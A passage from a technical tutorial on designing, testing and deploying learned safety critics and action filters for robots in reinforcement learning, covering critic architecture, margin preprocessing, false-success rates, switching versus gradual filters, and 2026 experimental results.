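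The alternative is to use a Q critic, either alongside V critics or in place of them. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) keeps V critics for reward and cost and adds a third critic that estimates the cost of an action. *Learning from Relative Action Credit for Escaping Local Minima* (Minelli, Turrisi and colleagues, 2026) replaces PPO's V critic with a Q critic and recovers V(s) by averaging the critic's values for 32 actions sampled from the actor. It gets a second advantage signal by comparing the chosen action with the other samples.

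The test task required a simulated seven-joint arm to grasp a peg and insert it into a tight hole. Ordinary PPO learned to lift the peg but never inserted it. Once every attempt ended in the same partial success, the critic predicted that result correctly, leaving only noise in the advantages. With the Q critic, the arm got past partial success after about 650 training iterations and reached about 95% of the maximum return, averaged over five runs. This result required both the Q critic and a minimum level of random exploration. With the same exploration, ordinary PPO either stalled or needed far more training. The experiment used an ordinary reward on a single task, but the same extra input would allow a PPO safety critic to score proposed actions.

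An action input helps only if the training data cover the actions that the critic must evaluate. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues point out in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) that a safety policy may never grasp anything, and a critic trained only on its actions then gives poor estimates for the grasping actions that a task policy proposes. They therefore train the critic on actions from both policies.

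### What the output layer can express

A safety value needs an output that can be positive or negative, and a plain linear output is enough. A tanh output, which lies between −1 and 1, also works if the engineer divides the margins by a constant so that they fit this range. However, learning slows near the limits because tanh is almost flat there, with a slope of only 0.02 at an output of 0.99.

A sigmoid output lies between 0 and 1, which suits a probability. A linear output can also learn probabilities, although it may return values such as 1.02 or −0.03. Using a sigmoid for a signed margin is a much worse mistake, because its output is always positive, so every state looks safe.

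Some networks end in a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. In the earlier safety chain with γ = 0.9, the correct values are −0.017, −0.13 and −0.2. The closest a critic with a ReLU output can get to the last value is 0. This has the same effect as setting the value after the last step to zero. The first two states get positive values and look safe, although failure is certain.

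Reward preprocessing can cause the same damage before the data reach the network. Clipping margins to the range from 0 to 1 turns every failure into a 0. DQN's original reward clipping keeps the sign of the margin but loses its size.

Subtracting the average margin is a less obvious mistake. It shifts every margin by the same amount, which moves the safety boundary. In the earlier drone example, the two routes have margins of 5, 5, −1, 5 and 1, 1, 1, 1, with an overall average of 2.25. After subtraction, every margin on the second route is −1.25, so the only route that stays out of the no-fly zone appears to be inside it the whole way. Dividing margins by a positive constant is harmless.

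A margin can have the right sign and still be a poor training signal. Nakamura and colleagues examined margins from classifiers trained on images labelled safe or failed. These margins are nearly flat except for a jump at the boundary. In a test with a simulated car, the critic using such a margin gave similarly high safety values to all the actions they sampled. With a smoother margin, it rated about half of those actions as less safe. To get smooth margins from the same labels, they added a penalty on steep slopes to the margin network's loss.

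The paper also proves that, under mild conditions, the steepness of the safety value is at most a constant times the steepness of the margin. A smooth margin is therefore enough for a smooth value, although the bound does not show that it is necessary. As printed, the paper's classifier loss takes minimums where it needs maximums, so it ignores every misclassified example.

### What the input leaves out

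Suppose two equally common situations give the critic the same input, but one has a safety value of 0.5 and the other −0.5. Training on squared error leads the critic to predict 0 for both, and a larger network would also predict 0.

The training code often already has the missing number, such as the worst margin so far, the time left or the remaining cost budget. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a method for teams of agents, gives its cost critic the highest cost so far. In an example from Sharpless and colleagues, a robot should cross a traffic cone if it still has to reach its target, but not if it has already reached the target. The robot's position is the same in both cases, so the policy needs a record of the past. Plain reach-avoid needs no such record in a deterministic environment.

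Sometimes no single observation contains the missing information. A camera cannot show how heavy a closed box is, but a robot arm's response to recent commands can reveal it. DQN's stack of four screen images is a simple form of memory. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) trains an encoder to turn the whole history into an estimate of the task's hidden properties. The estimate includes a mean and a measure of uncertainty, so it distinguishes a box that is probably light from one whose weight is still uncertain because the arm has only just picked it up. A safety actor and critic and a task actor and critic all use this estimate.

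A critic used only during training can receive information that the real robot lacks. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) trains a safety filter for a robot hand in simulation. The filter's critic receives privileged information about the state, while its actor receives only what is available on the real hand. This does not work if the critic has to approve actions on the real robot.

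### Shared and separate networks

An agent that pursues reward and safety needs a value estimate for each. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), actor-critic methods usually train separate critics for reward and cost.

One advantage of separate networks is that each critic can have its own training settings. Rao and colleagues raise the safety critic's discount factor from 0.85 to 0.99 during training and use a separate discount factor for the joint critic. Keswani and colleagues found that adding noise to the cost critic's training updates, and not only to the reward critics', made the cost estimates on a running task oscillate more and converge more slowly. Layers shared by the cost and reward critics could not be trained both with and without noise.

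Separate critics also prevent conflicting gradients in the value networks. Two gradients conflict if they point more than 90 degrees apart, so that a small step along one makes the other objective worse. A single actor is still trained on both objectives, so its gradients can conflict. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses these conflicts near the cost limit, where a step that raises reward also raises cost.

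*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) trains a TD3 actor on both an ordinary value and a worst-case value, and removes the opposing parts of the two gradients, as RAPCPO does. According to the paper, the PPO version of the method does not need this step.

Conflicts between reward and cost can be rare. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) found that they pulled the agent's exploration in opposing directions in under 10% of cases during the first 200,000 steps of navigation tasks. The paper suggests this was because reward and cost had similar scales and both signals were so sparse that most gradients were close to zero. Neither condition may hold for a robot arm whose reward and safety margin change at every step.

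Differences in scale are easier to fix. If reward advantages are around 100 and cost advantages around 1, adding them almost eliminates the effect of cost on the actor. *BCPPO* (2026), a constrained version of PPO, therefore normalises the two separately before combining them. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) does the same with three critics for a legged robot with an arm.

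It is harder to show that separate critics improve the final policy. In *Critic Architecture Matters*, Yardımcı (2026) trained a humanoid robot to reach for targets, once with a single critic and once with separate critics for walking and reaching. While standing, the robot took an average of 6.5 simulation steps to reach a target when trained with two critics and 22.6 when trained with one. But the test kept the fingers open, and the single-critic policy had learned to move them. When Yardımcı let that policy control the fingers, its average fell to 8.3 steps, or 1.3 times the two-critic average instead of 3.5 times. The two training runs also differed in their tasks, rewards and PPO update rule, so the critics may not explain the remaining gap either.

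The actor and critic can also share layers, as they do in some PPO code. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the two need different information from the environment, so a shared representation will generally not be optimal for both.

Sharing an encoder between the reward and safety critics makes the most sense when the input is complex, because training two large encoders takes a lot of compute. In *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026), the two critics are separate but use the output of one encoder. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains its encoder on both critics' losses, which should make the encoder less likely to discard information about an obstacle that doesn't affect reward.

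When the input is a short list of positions and speeds, separate networks add little computation and are a sensible default. For images, a shared encoder with separate critics is a reasonable compromise, and the angle between the two losses' gradients shows whether sharing is causing a conflict.

### Example: a fast robot arm with a safety filter

Suppose a six-jointed arm sorts parcels beside a person. It should work quickly but never touch the person, and a filter must be able to replace any dangerous action. An engineer could design the networks as follows:

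1. Use a signed margin for the distance to the person, and a sum of rewards for parcels sorted and energy used.
2. Train a SAC safety critic, because the controls are continuous and the filter has to score whatever action the task policy proposes. The safety actor supplies the replacement action. A PPO critic would need a fast, accurate simulator to do the same job.
3. Train the task policy with SAC as well. PPO would also work, but SAC's reward critic can rank several safe actions.
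4. Give both critics linear outputs, and leave entropy out of the safety target.
5. Include the positions and speeds of the arm and the person in the input, and add recent history if the parcels' weights vary. To prepare for the person's worst possible movement, add that movement as a second action input, as in ISAACS.
6. Keep the reward and safety networks separate, except for an image encoder if the arm relies on cameras.
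7. Train the safety critic on actions from both the task policy and the safety policy.

How the filter replaces an unsafe action also affects the reward. In Rao and colleagues' small test with exact values, switching to the safest action whenever the preferred one was unsafe gave an average return 0.45 below that of the best safe policy. Choosing the most rewarding safe action reduced the gap to 0.30. The arm could approximate this better rule by sampling actions from the task actor, discarding those the safety critic rejects, and taking the remaining action with the highest reward value. If none remain, the safety actor would choose the action.

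Nakamura and colleagues used a real robot arm to compare abrupt switching with a filter that changes the proposed action as little as possible. This filter, combined with a smoother margin and mixed training data, raised the rate of safe task completion from 38% to 80%.

If filtering still reduces reward too much, the engineer can train one policy on both objectives. JointSAC earned more reward than a policy with a separately trained switching filter on 10 of Rao and colleagues' 11 simulated tasks. The engineer would have to tune JointSAC's margin scale K, and would still need a separate safety critic to check actions from other programs.

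## Testing a learned safety value and using it to filter actions

The filter on the parcel-sorting arm depends on the sign of its critic's output. If the critic gives a dangerous movement a value of 0.1 instead of −0.1, the filter lets it through. The training loss doesn't show how often this happens, so the engineer has to compare the critic's predictions with what the robot does.

### Comparing predictions with outcomes

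The test has four steps:

1. Sample starting states from the whole range the robot may meet. Add extra ones where the critic's value is close to zero.
2. Record the sign of the critic's value in each state.
3. Run the trained policy from each state, without exploration noise, and record whether it succeeds.
4. Count false successes, where the critic predicted success and the policy failed, separately from false failures, where the critic predicted failure and the policy succeeded.

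For a pure safety value, success means staying safe until the run ends, so the run has to be long enough for a failure to appear.

A false success, in which the critic labels an unsafe state safe, can cause an accident, while a false failure makes a filter interrupt a harmless action. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between these errors. If 95% of the test states are safe, a critic that labels every state safe is 95% accurate but misses every unsafe state.

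Hsu and colleagues ran this test on their reach-avoid critics. Each simulated Dubins car had to reach a small circle without leaving a larger one. For the two-car attack-defence game, they ran the learned policies for 100 steps from each of 15⁶ (about 11 million) starting states.

| System | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dubins car, fast turning | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Dubins car, slow turning | 7.9% | 2.5% |
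| Lunar Lander | 20% | 4% |
| Attack-defence game | 23.3% | 6.7% |

The paper doesn't say what these rates are percentages of. If 100 of 1,000 test runs failed and the critic had predicted success for 20 of those 100, the false-success rate would be 20% as a share of failures but 2% as a share of all runs.

In every system, the more dangerous error, predicting success where the learned policy fails, has the higher rate. An exact discounted reach-avoid value would never predict success where it is impossible, so these errors come from the learned critic and policy. A better policy might have succeeded from some of these states, but the robot can use only the policy it learned.

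### Why a low average error can mislead

Suppose an engineer tests two critics on 1,000 states, of which 900 are far from the safety boundary and 100 have a true value of −0.05.

| | Error in the 900 distant states | Prediction in the 100 boundary states | Average error | False successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic A | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.019 | 100 |
| Critic B | 0.2, with the right sign | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0 |

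Critic A has about a tenth of critic B's average error, but it labels all 100 boundary states safe. These states may also be more common in deployment than in the test, because a filter that intervenes only at the boundary lets the task policy drive the robot up to it.

A high classification score also doesn't show that a network can help correct unsafe actions. Ahmed and Begum compared TAIL-Safe, their monitor for a robot arm, with a simpler network trained only to classify each step as safe or unsafe. The simpler network scored 0.987 on a scale where 1 means that every safe example ranks above every unsafe one. But its output was almost flat in 97.4% of the unsafe cases, so it gave no indication of how to improve the action. Following its slope produced a safe action only 6.9% of the time, according to a reference critic.

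The margin alone, without any prediction of the future, matched TAIL-Safe's score of 0.999 on individual steps. But in states where the margin looked fine and the episode later failed, TAIL-Safe's value separated safe from unsafe cases about three times as well as the margin did. A test set should therefore include such states, with their results reported separately.

### Testing against a stronger opponent

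A rollout is a weak test if its disturbances are weak. In the attack-defence game, the search by Hsu and colleagues described earlier overturned 33% of the attacker's wins, which shows that the learned defender was too weak a test.

The search covered 50 time steps divided into ten intervals, and the defender used only one of its three moves in each interval. If the defender's best sequence left the game undecided, the researchers searched again from the position it had reached.

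The true figure for that attacker is at least 33%, because a defender that could change its move at every step would have more options. The coarse moves also explain most of the 1.2% error in the other direction. In those cases the attacker escaped every sequence in the search, by an average margin of only 0.02, but lost to the learned defender.

Some successful defences began with odd moves, such as a seemingly pointless turn. These moves took the cars to positions that were rare in training, where the critic was inaccurate. A search this large is impractical for most robots, but an engineer can freeze the finished policy and train a new adversary against it.

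### How a safety filter works

At every control step, a basic filter does the following:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The filter scores the action.
3. If the score is at least a threshold ε, the robot executes the action.
4. Otherwise, the safety policy chooses the action.

*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* gives two ways to score an action from the task policy. The filter can use the critic's Q(s,a) directly, or it can use a world model to predict the next state and take the highest Q value over the actions available in that state. The second method adds the world model's errors, but the critic doesn't have to evaluate unusual actions from the task policy.

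With an exact critic, ε could be zero. In practice, a positive threshold allows for the critic's errors but lowers performance. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, measured this loss with a critic trained on an ordinary discounted sum of rewards. Each safe step earns up to 1, and entering a failed state at step t incurs a penalty of 1/(γᵗ(1 − γ)). After discounting, the penalty is 1/(1 − γ), which is always more than the sum of the earlier rewards, so they cannot offset it. The drawback is that the penalty can become very large. With γ = 0.99, it is about 270 at step 100 and 15,000 at step 500.

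Researchers tested the filter on a simulated car whose shortest route crossed a forbidden circle. Without the filter, 1.7% of episodes were safe and the average return was 46.4. With a threshold of about 67, every episode was safe but the return fell to 7.1. A Lagrangian method was equally safe and had a return of 2.8. The filter also worked with task policies it had not been trained with, keeping 98.8% of episodes safe with PPO and all of them with TD3. The researchers chose the threshold by trying different values, so a new task would need its own search.

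### Simulating before acting

A filter can also simulate what would happen instead of using the critic's score. Hsu and colleagues simulate the proposed action followed by the learned reach-avoid policy. If the simulated run reaches the goal safely, the robot may take the action. Otherwise, it follows the reach-avoid policy.

If the reach-avoid policy succeeds in simulation from the starting state, the robot always has a plan that works in the simulator, because each later action either has its own successful simulation or continues the last successful one. Using the simulated outcome as the prediction necessarily reduced the false-success rate to zero for both Dubins cars. The false-failure rates were 4.8% and 2.5%. These remaining errors are states where a better policy could have succeeded.

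A reach-avoid simulation can stop when the robot reaches the goal, but a pure safety simulation has to end somewhere the robot can certainly stay safe, such as standing still away from traffic. Otherwise, the robot could fail just after the simulation ends.

The guarantee holds only if the simulator is accurate. Ahmed and Begum built a digital twin, a simulated copy of the robot's workspace, from 100 photographs. It predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality. Sue and colleagues simulated a silicone limb that bends when wires inside it heat up, which was a harder case. Their best simulator was typically off by about 15°, and the limb had to stay within 30°. The filter kept the real limb within this limit only after they raised the threshold to 90, which made the filter very conservative.

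### Replacing an action or adjusting it

A switching filter discards the whole proposed action, even if a small change would make it safe. The language-conditioned filter by Tabbara and colleagues instead samples several actions from the safety actor and several slight variations of the proposed action. Of the candidates with a Q value of at least ε, it takes the one closest to the proposed action. This worked better overall than taking the safety actor's first sample.

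Kim and Kim (2026), in *Deep QP Safety Filter*, calculate the nearest acceptable action instead of sampling. Their filter minimises the squared distance from the proposed action, subject to

rate of change of V + αV ≥ 0

The safety value may therefore fall quickly when it is high, but it must not fall when it reaches zero. The coefficient α sets how fast it may fall.

Suppose a drone can change its speed instantly, so its safety value is its distance from the no-fly zone. The task policy outputs a velocity of 3 metres per second towards the zone, and α = 1.

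| Distance from the zone | Speed with a switching filter | Speed with the gradual filter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 3 m/s | 3 m/s |
| 2 m | 3 m/s | 2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 3 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0 m | Full speed away | 0 m/s |

The gradual filter intervenes more often but makes smaller corrections. Unlike a threshold, it also requires an estimate of how each action changes the safety value, which Kim and Kim train a second network to provide. They assume that the action affects the system's motion linearly, as forces and torques usually do. This makes the calculation a quadratic program (QP), which standard software solves quickly.

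When no action meets the condition, the filter picks the action that raises the estimated safety value fastest. In a million filtering steps per system, the filter never used this fallback on three simpler systems and used it in 0.23% of steps on a simulated hopping robot.

### Late and jerky interventions

The main objection to switching filters is that they intervene only at the last moment, with an abrupt correction. The robot may also jerk back and forth, because the task policy can propose the same unsafe action as soon as it regains control. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) notes that a controller that never lets the safety value fall is too conservative, so using the safety policy all the time does not solve these problems.

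Kim and Kim trained PPO with their gradual filter on a double pendulum and the hopping robot. The filtered PPO learned faster and failed much less often than PPO alone or PPO-Lagrangian. A switching version of the same filter did worse, which they take as evidence that switching does not suit unstable systems. However, they tested only one switching threshold, 0.2, and a better one might have narrowed the gap.

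The gradual rule also needs a value that accounts for future states. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) applied such a rule to a real robot arm, once with a reachability value and once with the plain distance to an obstacle. With the reachability value, the movement was smoother and corrections began 0.9 to 2.1 seconds before the closest approach, compared with about 0.1 seconds with the distance. The arm did not collide in either case.

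A filter can also switch too late to prevent a failure. If it checks only whether the current state is safe, it may allow an action that makes failure unavoidable by the next control step. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) addresses this by enlarging the unsafe set, so that the filter switches in any state from which the worst action and disturbance could reach the original unsafe set within one step. In a simulation with 0.2-second steps, a car hit an obstacle when using the original boundary but avoided it when using the enlarged one.

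Borquez proves that the car cannot cross the original boundary before the filter reacts. After the filter reacts, the proof assumes that the safety controller adjusts its action continuously, so it doesn't fully cover one that holds each action for a whole step. A Q critic trained at the robot's control rate reduces this problem, because Q(s,a) accounts for the result of holding action a for one step.

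#### Planning with the safety value

Even a smooth filter corrects a route that the task policy chose without regard to safety. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the safety value as a constraint in the planner. The planner repeatedly optimises a short sequence of actions, and the state at the end of the sequence must have a safety value of at least ε. The planner can therefore choose a different route early, much as JointSAC can by learning reward and safety together.

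They tested this on an arm that had to carry a heavy load around an obstacle:

| Test | Planner alone | Planner with a smooth filter | Safety value inside the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 8-step plans, 100 starts | 70% safe | 83% safe | 81% safe |
| Simulation, 15-step plans, 100 starts | 84% safe | 82% safe | 88% safe |
| Real arm, 10 trials | 30% safe | 40% safe | 80% safe |

The simulations show no clear advantage for the method over the filter, and ten trials on the real arm are too few to establish whether there is one. A larger ε is not always safer here, because it makes the planner's problem harder to solve. Across all the simulations, 72 of the method's 83 failures began when the planner could not satisfy the safety condition, although the critic still labelled the arm's state safe.

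### Results from 2026

**TAIL-Safe** has the best results of the recent filters, under narrow conditions. Ahmed and Begum trained its critic on about 500 simulated attempts per task, of which about 40% failed. When the critic rejects an action, the filter shifts it in up to ten small steps in the direction that raises the Q value. They then moved objects by up to 5 cm and rotated them by up to 30° to test the filter on a real arm:

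| Real-robot task | Without TAIL-Safe | With TAIL-Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up a piece of candy | 25% | 100% |
| Moving an object to a bowl | 20% | 100% |

Each condition had 50 attempts, and 50 successes in a row are still compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6%. The unfiltered success rate of 25% can't be exact, because it would mean 12.5 successes in 50 attempts.

On recorded data, the critic labelled 0.84% of unsafe states safe and 1.58% of safe states unsafe. Ahmed and Begum give two figures for how early the critic detects a failure, 410 milliseconds and 23 milliseconds. The arm makes a decision every 50 milliseconds, so only a 410-millisecond warning would leave time to react. They also report that predictions become unreliable when objects move further than they did in training.

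Language-conditioned filtering is harder because one critic has to enforce different written rules. Tabbara and colleagues tested their filter on 50 simulated scenes per task, with a task policy that did not account for the rules. The filter received either exact object positions or camera images.

| Task | Measure | No filter | Exact positions | Camera images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a block | Collisions | 76% | 46% | 46% |
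| Placing a block | Task success | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Wiping a table | Collisions | 84% | 48% | 72% |
| Wiping a table | Dirt removed | 62% | 8.6% | 6.4% |

On the wiping task, the filter almost stopped the work and still allowed many collisions. In the block task with camera images, it did distinguish between objects. In 74% of attempts the arm touched an object that the rule did not mention, and in 26% it touched a forbidden one. The filter distinguished much less between objects that were new to it, where the rates were 60% and 52%.

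Cross-robot filters work better when they are trained on several robots. In the five-robot experiment by Tabbara and colleagues, filters trained on four robots had collisions in 49.8% of episodes on a new robot, compared with 54.4% for filters trained on only one. The hardest transfer was from arms with six joints to an arm with seven, where collisions fell from 66.0% to 60.4%. Each evaluation took 73 milliseconds on the researchers' hardware, longer than the 40 milliseconds between the robots' actions. A simulator can pause while the filter runs, but a real robot would need a faster filter or slower control.

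**A filter for a robot hand** achieves a better trade-off. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* adds a learned correction, whose strength the operator can adjust, to each action. In tests, a real hand had to move objects into a series of positions without dropping them. With motion-capture cameras tracking the object, the filter reduced drops from 16 to 4, while the share of positions reached fell only from 95.2% to 91.5%. With a single camera on the wrist, drops fell from 88 to 46.

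### Finding the fault

When a critic fails these tests, the margin is a good first thing to check, because the labels behind it may be wrong. Tabbara and colleagues asked eleven vision-language models to label 250 images of failures and 250 of safe states. The best model recognised 56% of the failures. Two models labelled every image safe, and a critic trained on their labels would learn that no state is dangerous.

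The opposite can happen when a margin combines several scores, as it does in TAIL-Safe. When Ahmed and Begum weighted the scores for visibility, recognition and grasping equally, the method identified only 1.9% of the safe states as safe, because the gripper always blocks the camera's view during a grasp. With learned weights that change during the task, it identified 98.4%.

| Symptom | Possible cause | Check |
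|---|---|---|
| Every state judged safe | The data contain no failures, or the labels miss them | Count the negative margins and compare a sample with labels made by hand |
| Every state judged safe | The code sets the value after a failure to zero | Print the training target for the last step before a crash |
| Every state judged safe | The output layer or reward clipping removes negative numbers | Train on one failed state and see whether the output becomes negative |
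| Every state judged safe | γ is too low to carry the failure back in time | Calculate the values along one recorded failure by hand |
| Every state judged unsafe | The margin is negative during normal work, or has the wrong sign | Plot the margin along several successful runs |
| Every state judged unsafe | Small underestimates build up as γ rises | Track the value of a state that is certainly safe, such as standing still |
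| Values stuck near zero | The chosen update gives every safe state a value of zero | Compare the update with the table of updates in "Making a worst-moment objective trainable" |
| Values stuck near zero | γ was too high at the start, so learning stalled | Restart at γ = 0.8 and raise it in stages |
| Good training scores, failures from new starts | Training began from too few kinds of state | Test new starting states, including some close to failure |
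| Good training scores, failures from new starts | The training opponent or disturbance was too weak | Freeze the policy and train a new adversary against it |
| Good training scores, failures from new starts | The simulator differs from the real robot | Replay recorded robot actions in the simulator and compare the results |
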